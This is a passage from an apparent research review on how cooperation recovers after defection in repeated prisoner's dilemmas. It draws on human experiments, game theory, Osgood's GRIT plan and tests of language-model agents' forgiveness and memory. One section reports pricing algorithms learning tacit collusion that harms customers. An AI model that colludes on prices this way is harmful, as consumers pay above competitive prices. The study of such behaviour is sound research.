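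With the standard payoffs, one such round is enough if δ is at least 2/3. The offender gains 2 by cheating, then loses 3 by earning 0 instead of 3. The victim earns 5 in that round, so has no reason to skip it. An offender who defects again earns 1 instead of 0 but delays the return to cooperation by another round.

Contrite tit-for-tat prescribes this sequence after a mistake. Win-stay lose-shift prescribes a round of mutual defection, which both players would do better to skip. The argument suggests that forgiveness is most credible when the offender first accepts a loss that benefits the victim. Immediate forgiveness invites the next defection, while the offender may not believe a threat never to forgive. The LLM agent described earlier responded to this kind of concession when it resumed cooperation after its partner took less than a fair share.

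Requiring punishments to survive renegotiation changes how players can punish in the prisoner's dilemma, but not how much they can cooperate. Farrell and Maskin show that sufficiently patient players can still sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than mutual defection. The requirement is more restrictive in other games. For example, two firms competing on price can sustain full collusion only if each gets at least about 32% of the profits. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found an error in the proof of the general theorem behind these results, but showed that the theorem's conditions still hold.

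The theory applies less clearly to a long collapse in which both players have defected many times, because there may be no clear offender to pay compensation. But the same reasoning implies that players who can talk shouldn't remain in mutual defection, since both would gain by agreeing to stop. Vespa and colleagues' students who could chat cooperated at high rates, which fits this prediction, but they were starting new games rather than repairing old ones.

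### How people play when moves can go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested how people deal with accidental defections. They had 384 people at Harvard play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. After every round, the game continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main sessions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's, so they couldn't tell whether a partner had defected by accident or on purpose.

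A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. When the partner gained 3 points, constant defection was the only stable outcome, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds near the end of the session. With the larger gains, cooperation could be stable, and people cooperated in 49–61% of rounds.

Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency from forgiveness. A lenient player keeps cooperating after the partner's first defection. A forgiving player punishes defection but then returns to cooperation. One common strategy, tit-for-two-tats, is both lenient and forgiving because it defects only after the partner defects twice in a row, and stops as soon as the partner cooperates. Another strategy is lenient but unforgiving. After three consecutive rounds in which at least one player defected, it defects forever. The researchers found no sign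 of anyone using win-stay lose-shift in the main sessions.

They also calculated how many points each strategy would earn per game against the mix of strategies that people actually used:

| Strategy | Partner gains 3 | Partner gains 4 | Partner gains 5 | Partner gains 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Defect forever after one defection | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
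| Defect forever after three bad rounds | 1.8 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 29.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0.7 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 25.4 |

Leniency raised earnings whenever cooperation could be stable and lowered them substantially when it couldn't. Forgiveness made less difference. When the benefit of cooperation was highest, tit-for-two-tats earned only 1.5% more than the strategy that waited for three bad rounds and then never forgave. This is probably because such a patient strategy seldom starts punishing a cooperative partner. If both players intend to cooperate, the chance that any three given rounds all contain a mistake is only about 1%. In a much longer game, permanent punishment would begin more often, so forgiveness should increase earnings more.

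A player could have exploited this leniency by defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats. But this would have earned only about 1% more than the best cooperative strategy when cooperating gave the partner 4 or 5 points, and 0.2% more when it gave the highest benefit. Hardly anyone seems to have tried it.

People were also more tolerant when a defection might have been an accident. With the benefit held at 8 points, the rates were:

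| Chance that a move is reversed | Rounds with cooperation | Lenient after a first defection | Forgiving after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Many players said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Their tolerance appears to have been mostly strategic, since players who later gave more money to a stranger were not consistently more lenient or forgiving.

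After a collapse that began with deliberate defection, the row without accidents is probably the better guide. If two players in mutual defection each returned to cooperation with probability 0.19 per round, they would take between seven and eight rounds on average to both return, almost as long as an entire game in this experiment. This estimate is rough, because the 19% comes mainly from players who had recently been cooperating, and people who have defected for much longer may forgive less.

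FORRT's database of replications lists one repeat, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, of the study *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. It counts the repeat as successful because the effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original.

At the three higher levels of benefit from cooperation, between 9% and 16% of participants defected in more than 85% of all their rounds, although they would have earned more by cooperating. Participants as a whole cooperated in the first round of a game 72% of the time if their previous partner had opened by cooperating, and 65% of the time if not. The persistent defectors did not respond this way, so a more forgiving partner would probably have lost points to them without changing how they played.

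## Do AI agents forgive a defection, and does memory get in the way?

Economists saw AI agents return to cooperation after a defection before anyone tested language models for it, but the cooperation was price collusion, so its recovery harmed customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market, couldn't communicate and weren't told to collude. They still learned to charge well above the competitive price, though somewhat less than a monopolist would.

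The researchers then forced one program to cut its price once. Its rival temporarily cut prices too, and both gradually returned to their earlier high prices. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AIs Quickly Learn to Collude* (2019), larger price cuts drew heavier punishment.

Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices of the last few rounds. After each round, it updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

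new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ how much it values the future. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random. These random trials may explain why the programs learned to forgive. A rival cannot distinguish a random low price from a defection, so two programs that responded to low prices with permanent price wars would have earned little during training. Limited memory may also have helped, because once a price cut had dropped out of memory, it could affect the programs only through the prices that followed it.

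This learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. An LLM agent usually hasn't been trained on the game it is playing, so there is less reason to expect it to stop punishing at the right moment.

### GPT-4 after a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested whether five early language models forgive a defection. The models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, knowing the length in advance. Each player earned 8 points for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection, 10 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. One partner was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Against this program, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in every later round.

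GPT-4 gained from this because the program never retaliated. It earned 90 points, and would have earned 72 if it had returned to cooperation in the second round. But self-interest alone doesn't explain its behaviour, which depended on the partner's one defection. Against an otherwise identical partner that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, when it could have earned 100 by always defecting.

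The other models show that this wasn't a general feature of language models:

| Rounds in which the model defected | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 90% |
| text-davinci-003 | 90% | 10% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 90% | 80% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 punished the single defection once and then cooperated for the rest of the game, but it exploited the partner that had never defected.

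To check whether the wording of the prompt explained GPT-4's result, Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, the currency, the cover story and the length of the game, but GPT-4 remained reluctant to forgive. Information about the partner made more difference. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. When they told it that the other player could make mistakes, it started cooperating again. Both statements suggest that a defection is an isolated event, but the first also implies that GPT-4 can exploit the partner safely. The people in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment were also more forgiving when moves could go wrong.

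### Forgiving a betrayal and leaving mutual defection

Newer models often cooperate from start to finish, so there is no defection to forgive. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had five models play one another and themselves for ten rounds. No model defected except GPT-5, which did so in the last round if it knew the game was about to end. To find out how the models would respond to a defection, the researchers described the outcome of a previous round and asked for the next move. They did this 50 times for each possible outcome, with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and neutral names for the moves.

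In the table below, the first three columns of figures show how often each model cooperated. The last two show how many rounds two copies of the model would need, on average, to return to mutual cooperation. These recovery times are calculated from the observed rates, assuming that each copy sees only the previous round and that neither makes further mistakes.

| Model | After being exploited | After exploiting the partner | After mutual defection | Recovery from one mistaken defection | Recovery from mutual defection |
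|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | Never | 1 round |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | 9.5 rounds | 8.5 rounds |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | Never | Never |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% | about 100% | 3.2 rounds | 1 round |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% | 3.9 rounds | 3.6 rounds |

GPT-5's recovery times assume that it always cooperates after mutual defection, as do the two standard strategies that Pal and colleagues compare it with.

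Only Llama ever cooperated immediately after being exploited. But four of the five models were willing to cooperate after mutual defection, which matters more for a pair whose cooperation has already collapsed. After one mistaken defection, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would alternate defections indefinitely, as two tit-for-tat players would, but if both have defected, both cooperate in the next round. This makes the model easy to exploit, since a partner that always defects could take advantage of it every second round.

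Showing the models two past rounds instead of one had mixed effects. Claude now defected after a round of mutual cooperation if the partner had exploited it in the round before, so the extra memory could undo a repair that had just succeeded. GPT-5 used the extra memory to accept punishment. If it had exploited the partner and was exploited in the next round, it then cooperated, as contrite tit-for-tat would.

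The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Llama 3.3 forgave when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", but not when the prompt gave a probability, even 1%, that the game would end after each round. When Pal and colleagues told the models to get more points than the other agent, four of the five always defected, and Llama defected permanently after one defection. The vending machine sellers had a similar goal, which may be one reason their truces kept breaking. When asked to consider fair outcomes, all five models cooperated after mutual defection.

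### Two weaker tests of forgiveness

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, define forgiveness as the share of a partner's defections that a player answers with immediate cooperation. This measure doesn't distinguish between cooperating after a betrayal and cooperating after both players defected. In Pal and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 never forgave a betrayal but always returned to cooperation after mutual defection, so its score would depend on how often each situation arose. Singh and colleagues' table of forgiveness scores covers only classical strategies, not language models.

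They also changed the partner's strategy mid-game. An unnamed language model took 3.7 rounds to adapt, compared with 5.4 for ten human participants. But the study's text and table contradict each other on whether people or the model cooperated more afterwards, so we can't tell from it whether models recover better than people.

The forced betrayal in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, described earlier, used Google's Gemini Pro, which quickly returned to cooperation after its partner's concession. In Pal and colleagues' study, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated only once in 50 trials after exploiting a cooperative partner. The two tests used different games and prompts, and probably different versions of the model. The sample prompt for the first paper's other game told agents to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploited them. If the betrayal test used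 similar instructions, the agent may have just been following them, which could explain part of the contrast. The paper also reports no repetitions of the betrayal test, so the result could be due to chance.

In these studies, how readily AI agents forgave a defection varied by model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were unforgiving by default, but several newer models readily switched to cooperation after mutual defection. In most of the tests, the agents were told about only one or two past rounds, but a deployed agent may see a much longer record.

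### What happens as the record gets longer

*The Memory Curse* tested seven open models in four games of up to 500 rounds, with copies of the same model playing each other. The researchers varied the history length (the number of past rounds an agent sees before choosing) from 0 to 80 and ran each combination three times. They instructed the agents to earn as much as possible in the long run and told them that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another.

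The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it gets 2 extra points and the other loses 2, so a player gains by claiming slightly less than the partner. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In the trust game, two players choose simultaneously and earn 10 each if both cooperate or 4 each if both defect.

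Cooperation fell as the record grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, it stayed at 90% or more at every history length from two rounds up. Five combinations show how much the results varied:

| Cooperation rate | No past rounds shown | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
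| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 0% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |

GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B are open models from OpenAI. The larger one cooperated perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma but almost never in the public goods game with a long record, so a model that resists the effect in one game may not resist it in another. Some of the 18 declines are small, such as Mistral's 3-point fall in the trust game.

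A longer record can do so much damage because it is more likely to contain an accidental defection. Suppose two agents each defect by accident in 1% of rounds. A record of two rounds contains at least one defection about 4% of the time, but a record of 80 rounds does about 80% of the time. An agent that retaliates whenever it sees a defection in the record would therefore nearly always cooperate when the record is short and rarely when it is long. Its retaliation then adds more defections to the record.

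Five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round of the prisoner's dilemma once they could see any history. Memory did no harm in these games, but the records contained almost nothing to forgive, so the games don't show how the models would have responded to a betrayal.

Chance also mattered more when agents had longer histories. Llama-4-Scout's average cooperation in the public goods game fell from 82.6% with two rounds of history to 45.8% with 80, while the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.2 to 24 percentage points. Groups with identical settings could end up with very different cooperation rates, probably because early defections stayed visible for so long.

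The agents' written reasoning also changed. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, words about cooperation were 57% less common with the longest of these records than with the shortest, while words about risk and betrayal were only slightly less common. With 20 rounds of history, one agent in the public goods game gave itself the rule "Only switch to A0 if both opponents play A0 together", where A0 means contributing. If all three members of a group adopt this rule after a collapse, nobody will contribute first.

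### A false record of cooperation

A long prompt might confuse a model whatever the prompt contains. To test this, the researchers kept the record at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced most of it with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Only the most recent rounds were real. The table compares this with the full true record and with a true record of just two rounds:

| Cooperation in the trust game | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 78 false rounds and 2 real ones |
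|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |

All five models cooperated more with the false record even though it was as long as the true one, which is strong evidence that the record's content matters. Hiding most of Llama-3.3-70B's record raised its cooperation from 7% to 51%, and inventing a good past raised it to 97%. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the partner look reliable, not only from hiding past defections.

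The benefit shrank as the agents saw more of what had really happened. With 40 real rounds and 40 false ones, Gemma's cooperation fell back to 10.6%. In the traveller's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time when the false rounds were all cooperative, but only 3.1% when they included some mutual defection.

### When only one side remembers

Shortening every agent's record may be impossible when different companies run the agents. The researchers therefore paired an agent that saw two rounds with a copy of the same model that saw 80. In the trust game, Gemma cooperated 51% of the time when both agents had short records and 10% when both had long ones. Shortening only one agent's record raised the pair's overall rate from 10% to 28%, but that agent cooperated 38% of the time and its partner only 18%. In all five models tested, the agent with the short record cooperated more than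 its partner, by 10 to 28 percentage points.

These results support the earlier concern that an agent whose record is deleted may end up cooperating alone. They also show that one agent's long memory can harm the rest of its group. In the public goods game, groups of GPT-OSS-20B agents with short records cooperated 47% of the time, and replacing one member with a long-memory agent reduced this to 28%. Llama-4-Scout was an exception, as its mixed groups cooperated about 90% of the time, more than groups with only short or only long records.

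### Less reasoning, or different reasoning

The researchers then removed the instruction to reason in writing, so the agents gave only their move. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game rose from 6.9% to 100%. Of the 28 combinations of model and game at this history length, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17, lower in four and unchanged in seven.

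Agents that cooperate more without written reasoning may be acting on a default rather than forgiving their partners. Without reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma even when it could see no history, compared with 36% of the time with reasoning. It seems to have cooperated in that game whatever its partner had done. In the public goods game, Gemma contributed 53% of the time when it reasoned over 80 rounds and never when it didn't reason. Removing written reasoning may therefore lead to either consistent cooperation or consistent free-riding.

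In another test, the researchers instead changed the kind of reasoning by training Mistral-7B on examples from the public goods game that emphasised future benefits. With 80 rounds of history, the trained model's cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. The last three gains are notable because the training did not include those games, some of which used different labels for the moves.

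It is less clear that the model learned to think ahead. The researchers selected the training examples for their reasoning, not for the chosen move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model could simply have learned to cooperate in any game of this kind, and that habit would also carry over to new games. Researchers could test this by playing the trained model against a partner that keeps defecting. A model that thinks about future earnings should eventually stop cooperating, while one that has learned always to cooperate would continue.

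### People also cooperate best with a short record

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, tested how memory affects cooperation among 368 students in Beijing. The students played at least 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, with a randomly chosen anonymous partner in each round. Students couldn't identify their partners, so the experimenters could control how much history they saw. Depending on the session, the screen showed a student's last zero to four encounters with the current partner.

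Without any history, cooperation fell to about 10%. It was highest, at around 60%, when students saw two encounters, and significantly lower when they saw four. Ma and colleagues explain the peak with two opposing effects. A longer record of cooperation makes people less likely to betray a partner, but a longer record that includes defections makes them less willing to cooperate. In the model that they fitted to the results, a student who remembers L encounters cooperates with probability

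(share of remembered moves in which the partner cooperated)^(0.097 × L) × (1 − 0.30^L).

If the partner has always cooperated, this gives 70% with one remembered encounter, 91% with two and 99% with four. If the partner defected in half of the remembered encounters, it gives 80% with two and 76% with four. More memory therefore protects cooperation that is going well but makes damaged cooperation slightly harder to repair.

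The students' behaviour after a record of nothing but defection is more relevant to recovery. They returned to cooperation significantly more often when they saw one encounter than when they saw two to four. But part of this difference would arise even if memory had no effect, because a longer record takes more bad encounters to fill with defection. The longer records therefore probably involved more stubborn pairs.

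In both the human and LLM experiments, some memory was better than none, but more wasn't always better. However, the lengths of memory tested differed greatly. *The Memory Curse* presents the human experiment as evidence that excessively long memory damages cooperation, but the longest record in that experiment covered only four encounters. The students never saw a record of 80 rounds, and people might well ignore or summarise most of one.

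### Would a shorter record rescue a collapsed pair?

The LLM memory experiments show more clearly how to keep cooperation from declining than how to restore it. The researchers set the history length at the start of each game and left it unchanged, and even the false records were in place from the beginning. So no agent in these tests went through a collapse with its full memory and then had that memory shortened.

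If an experimenter shortened two agents' memory after a collapse, the agents would see only recent mutual defection, and recovery would depend on how the model responds to it. Based on Pal and colleagues' figures, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that could see only the last round would return to cooperation immediately, while two copies of GPT-4o would continue to defect, so deleting older rounds would not help them.

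Some indirect evidence suggests that shortening the record could work. An agent that sees only two rounds of history can't tell two rounds of mutual defection from two hundred, except by the round number in the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in long games with this much history, so it must have either avoided repeated mutual defection or usually escaped from it, but the averages don't show which. Researchers could find out by starting the agents from a record of mutual defection and counting the rounds until both cooperate. Repeating the experiment with current leading models would also be useful, since the seven in *The Memory Curse* are smaller or older.

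A false record would probably be more effective than a short one, but it would also protect real defectors. Suppose an agent sees 78 invented rounds of cooperation followed by two real rounds in which its partner defected. The partner may have defected by accident after a long run of cooperation, or it may have defected in every round. Both histories produce the same record, so the agent can't forgive the first partner without also being exploited by the second. Telling the agent truthfully that moves sometimes go wrong avoids this problem, because the agent can still see how often its partner defects. This was enough to make GPT-4 cooperate again.

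## When should a cooperative overture be made, and when is it exploited?

A forgiving rule or a short memory helps a pair recover only once one player has cooperated. If both keep defecting, one of them has to make an overture, which means cooperating while the other still defects. The player who does this earns 0 points instead of 1, while the partner gains 4 extra points, so each player would prefer the other to go first.

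### How likely an answer has to be

Suppose two players have settled into mutual defection, and one of them cooperates for two rounds, continuing only if the partner cooperates from the second round on. The overture has to last two rounds because the partner can't respond to the first cooperative move until the second round. A partner who copies the previous move would cooperate in round two, and if the first player had already gone back to defecting, the two would start a feud like the one between tit-for-tat players.

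The first round loses the player 1 point for certain. Let n be the number of rounds left after it, and p the probability that the partner reciprocates. If the partner does, the player earns 3 instead of 1 in each of the n rounds, for a total gain of 2n − 1. If not, the player loses another point in the second round and gives up, 2 points worse off. The overture therefore pays if p(2n − 1) is at least 2(1 − p), which means

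p ≥ 2/(2n + 1).

In a game of uncertain length, where each round leads to another with probability 0.75, the same reasoning gives a threshold of about 26%. The threshold for cooperating at the start of a new game was 20% under the same conditions. An overture has a higher threshold because its first round is a certain loss, while a willing partner in a new game may cooperate immediately.

The formula assumes that the partner would otherwise defect for the rest of the game, that it responds in the second round or not at all, and that both players then cooperate to the end. The last assumption is often wrong in games of known length, where people and AI agents tend to defect near the end. If the partner instead reciprocates for k rounds and then defects, and both players defect from then on, the player loses 1 point at the start, gains 2k, and loses 1 more when the partner defects. The required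 probability becomes 1/k.

| Rounds left after the first | Chance of an answer needed if the partner then always cooperates | Chance needed if the partner defects in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 18% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |
| 20 | 5% | 5% |

A betrayal in the final round hardly matters when many rounds remain, but with two rounds left it cancels any gain from the overture. An early betrayal reduces the payoff substantially even in a long game. If the partner is likely to defect again after two rounds of cooperation, an overture is worth making only if the partner has at least a 50% chance of reciprocating, however many rounds remain.

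These figures favour making an overture early. Its expected gain is p(2n + 1) − 2, so each round of waiting reduces it by 2p points if p stays the same. With p at 0.3 and ten rounds left after the first, the expected gain is 4.3 points. If the player waits five rounds, p would have to rise to about 0.57 for the overture to be worth as much. Waiting makes sense only if something is likely to make the partner much more receptive.

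A failed overture makes a second one less attractive, partly because less time remains and partly because the failure is evidence that the partner is unwilling to cooperate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the partner is willing, and a willing partner responds to any one overture half the time. The first overture then has a 15% chance of success, which is enough to justify making it with ten rounds left. If it fails, the chance that the partner is willing falls to about 18%, and the chance that a second overture succeeds falls to about 9%. That is below the roughly 12% needed to justify trying again immediately.

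No overture can succeed against a partner that never forgives. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played against such a program, and some cooperated again after they had defected. Those who scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection made this mistake more often.

### Why unlimited patience invites exploitation

The player's willingness to give up after two rounds also affects the partner's choice. If n rounds remain after the first cooperative move, a partner who understands the plan can defect once more, earning 5 and then 1 in each later round, for a total of n + 4. Reciprocating earns 3n, so even a partner who cares only about its own points does better by reciprocating if more than two rounds remain. But if the player will cooperate whatever happens, the partner earns 5n by defecting throughout, and only goodwill gives it a reason to reciprocate.

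In *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, Keiffer and Deutsch compared people's responses to three programmed partners, which the players believed were human. One always cooperated, one always defected, and one cooperated first and then copied the player's previous move. In the ordinary two-person game, mutual cooperation earned each player 10 cents and mutual defection cost each 10 cents. A lone defector won 20 cents and a lone cooperator lost 20.

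Over 30 rounds, people cooperated an average of 21.7 times with the partner that copied them, 17.2 times with the one that always cooperated and 8.0 times with the one that always defected. Each average comes from only six people, so the difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. But the researchers also tested five variations of the game and recorded what players expected before each move. In five of the six games, people who expected cooperation were most likely to defect when their partner always cooperated, and least likely when it copied them.

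The exception was a game with the same payoffs described differently, so whether people exploit a generous partner evidently depends on more than the payoffs. Players read that cooperating earned them 10 cents and did nothing to the other person, while defecting earned them 20 cents and cost the other person 30. With this description, people cooperated with the unconditional cooperator in 26.2 of 30 rounds. With another description, in which cooperating gave the other person 10 cents and defecting earned the player 10 cents, people cooperated in only 5.7. Keiffer and Deutsch suggest that the first description made defection look greedy, though they had no data to test this.

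An unconditional cooperator also gives a player no reason to change. In the ordinary game, people cooperated with this partner in anywhere from 1 to all 30 rounds. Keiffer and Deutsch attribute this wide range to the partner rewarding whichever choice a player starts with.

The copying partner punishes exploitation but, like any tit-for-tat player, can't end a collapse. One of the six people who faced it cooperated only once in 30 rounds. Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviews laboratory experiments and studies of relations between nations, and recommends that a player generally reciprocate but make unilateral cooperative moves when both sides are stuck in competition.

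### Partners who change course

The unconditional cooperators in these experiments were generous from the first round, whereas a player who makes an overture after a collapse has usually been defecting. Harford and Solomon (1967), in *"Reformed sinner" and "lapsed saint" strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, studied partners that switched from defection to cooperation (reformed sinners) and from cooperation to defection (lapsed saints).

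How a reformed sinner behaves after reforming also matters. Keiffer and Deutsch describe an earlier experiment by Deutsch and colleagues in which people cooperated most with a partner that neither returned their hostility nor let them gain from it. They cooperated less with partners that punished hostility or responded to it with generosity. *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1967) reports a replication that automated the procedure so that the experimenter couldn't influence the players. The results were very similar, except that a reformed sinner who turned the other cheek won less cooperation than in the first experiment. A sudden change to unlimited generosity is therefore one of the less dependable ways to make an overture.

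Conciliation can still work after a long or bitter conflict. *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates* (Lindskold, Betz and Walters, 1986) reports two studies in which 200 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a simulated partner that could send messages. In the first study, the partner began by making the conflict worse in one of four ways: it ignored what the player did for a long time, always defected, responded faster to competition than to cooperation, or used threats to force cooperation that it then exploited. When the partner switched to carefully announced conciliation, cooperation rose significantly in all four conditions.

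In the second study, the partner first sent threats, insults or challenges. Players again cooperated once the partner became conciliatory. When the partner went back to competing without announcing it, the players became highly competitive again, so the earlier conciliation had done little to prevent a relapse. Lindskold and colleagues conclude that one party can quickly change a cooperative or competitive atmosphere by clearly acting against it.

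These results show that a late overture can succeed and, from the calculation, what agents lose by waiting. They do not show whether an early, delayed or repeated overture works best, because the experiments did not compare the same overture at different times.

### Announcing concessions in advance

The conciliatory plan in Lindskold's experiments came from the psychologist Charles Osgood, who proposed it in the early 1960s as a way out of the Cold War arms race. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces a small concession, invites the other to reciprocate, and carries out the concession as promised whether or not the other side agrees. It continues making concessions for a while even if the other side doesn't respond, but keeps the means to defend itself and retaliates in a limited way if exploited. If the other side reciprocates,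 the concessions grow.

The plan's announcement makes a reply more likely because the other side knows that the concession is neither an accident nor a trick. Keeping the concession small limits the loss if no reply comes, and retaliation makes exploitation less profitable.

A well-known example came in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. The sequence fits Osgood's plan. But the crisis had given both governments other reasons to reduce tension, so this episode alone can't show that the concession caused the response.

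*Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) tested the plan with 96 people. For the first ten rounds, a simulated partner cooperated half the time. For the next ten, it either continued this way or announced and carried out a conciliatory strategy that included some retaliation. In the last ten rounds, it always cooperated with all participants.

People cooperated more with the conciliatory partner, even when they saw its move before choosing their own and so could exploit it without risk. The conciliatory partner presumably also cooperated more often than the other one, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the announcements from the effect of the moves.

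The last ten rounds are more informative because all the players then had the same fully cooperative partner. Those who had experienced the announced conciliation still cooperated more. Players therefore responded to how the partner had come to cooperate as well as to its current behavior, though some may have continued a habit from the previous ten rounds. The experiment also didn't start from a complete collapse, since the partner was cooperating half the time.

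### Making the first step small

A smaller overture can be worth making even when the other player is less likely to reciprocate. Suppose the two players can cooperate on a tenth of their dealings and defect on the rest. A two-round overture on this scale loses 0.2 points if it fails, instead of 2. If it succeeds and both players then cooperate fully, the player who made it gains 18.1 points with ten rounds left after the first, compared with 19 for a full-sized overture. The chance of reciprocation needed to justify the overture falls from about 10% to 1%. With only two rounds left, it falls from 40% to 9%.

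Starting small gives up 0.9 points if the partner reciprocates and saves 1.8 if it doesn't, so it is the better choice only when the partner is less than two-thirds likely to reciprocate.

A small step is less useful against a partner who reciprocates it in order to exploit a larger one. If the partner matches a first step of one-tenth and then defects when the player cooperates fully, the player ends up 0.9 points worse off. If the player had instead cooperated fully from the start, and the partner had reciprocated for one round before defecting, the player would have broken even.

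Increasing the stakes gradually solves this problem. The player could cooperate on 10% of the dealings for two rounds, then on 20%, 40%, 80% and 100%, moving up only when the partner has matched the previous step. No matter when the partner defects, the player loses at most 0.2 points overall, because the gains from earlier steps cover most or all of the loss. But with ten rounds left after the first, the gain from lasting cooperation falls from 19 points to 14.9. Gradual concessions therefore suit pairs that have little trust but many rounds left.

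Experimenters can't test gradual overtures in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because each move is either fully cooperative or fully uncooperative. *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, by Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, used a version with degrees of cooperation. AI agents that set prices or choose how much to contribute can also take small steps, so experimenters could test gradual overtures with them.

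### People who keep cooperating with new partners

An overture that fails with one partner may still help if it changes how that partner treats others. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) studied this with 94 people, who each played up to 400 prisoner's dilemmas over 20 weekdays. Each game lasted ten rounds, with a new, anonymous partner chosen at random. The payoffs were 7 for defecting alone, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating alone.

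During the first week, players defected earlier and earlier in their games, as the theory of unravelling predicts. But from the seventh day on, the usual round of first defection stayed about the same. Over the whole experiment, players cooperated in more than 84% of their moves.

Mao and colleagues attribute this to 36 players, almost 40% of the total, whom they call resilient cooperators. These players hardly ever defected first, even in the last round. As a result, they earned significantly less than the others on every day after the first. For example, if a resilient cooperator's partner defects from round nine on, the cooperator earns 44 points over the game and the partner earns 50.

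Once a partner defected, resilient cooperators defected too for the rest of the game, then started the next game by cooperating again. In effect, they made an overture to each new partner while limiting how much that partner could exploit them.

This minority of resilient cooperators can give selfish players a reason to cooperate. If everyone else always defects, a selfish player could still cooperate until the last round, or until the partner defects. Against a resilient cooperator, this strategy earns 52 points, 18 more than constant defection. Against a constant defector, it earns 28 points, 2 fewer than constant defection. Switching to it therefore raises the player's average score if resilient cooperators make up more than 10% of the population.

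In Mao and colleagues' simulation of players who learn from experience, the critical share of resilient cooperators is about the same. Below that share, cooperation unravelled all the way to the first round. With 40% resilient cooperators, cooperation remained stable for 4,000 games.

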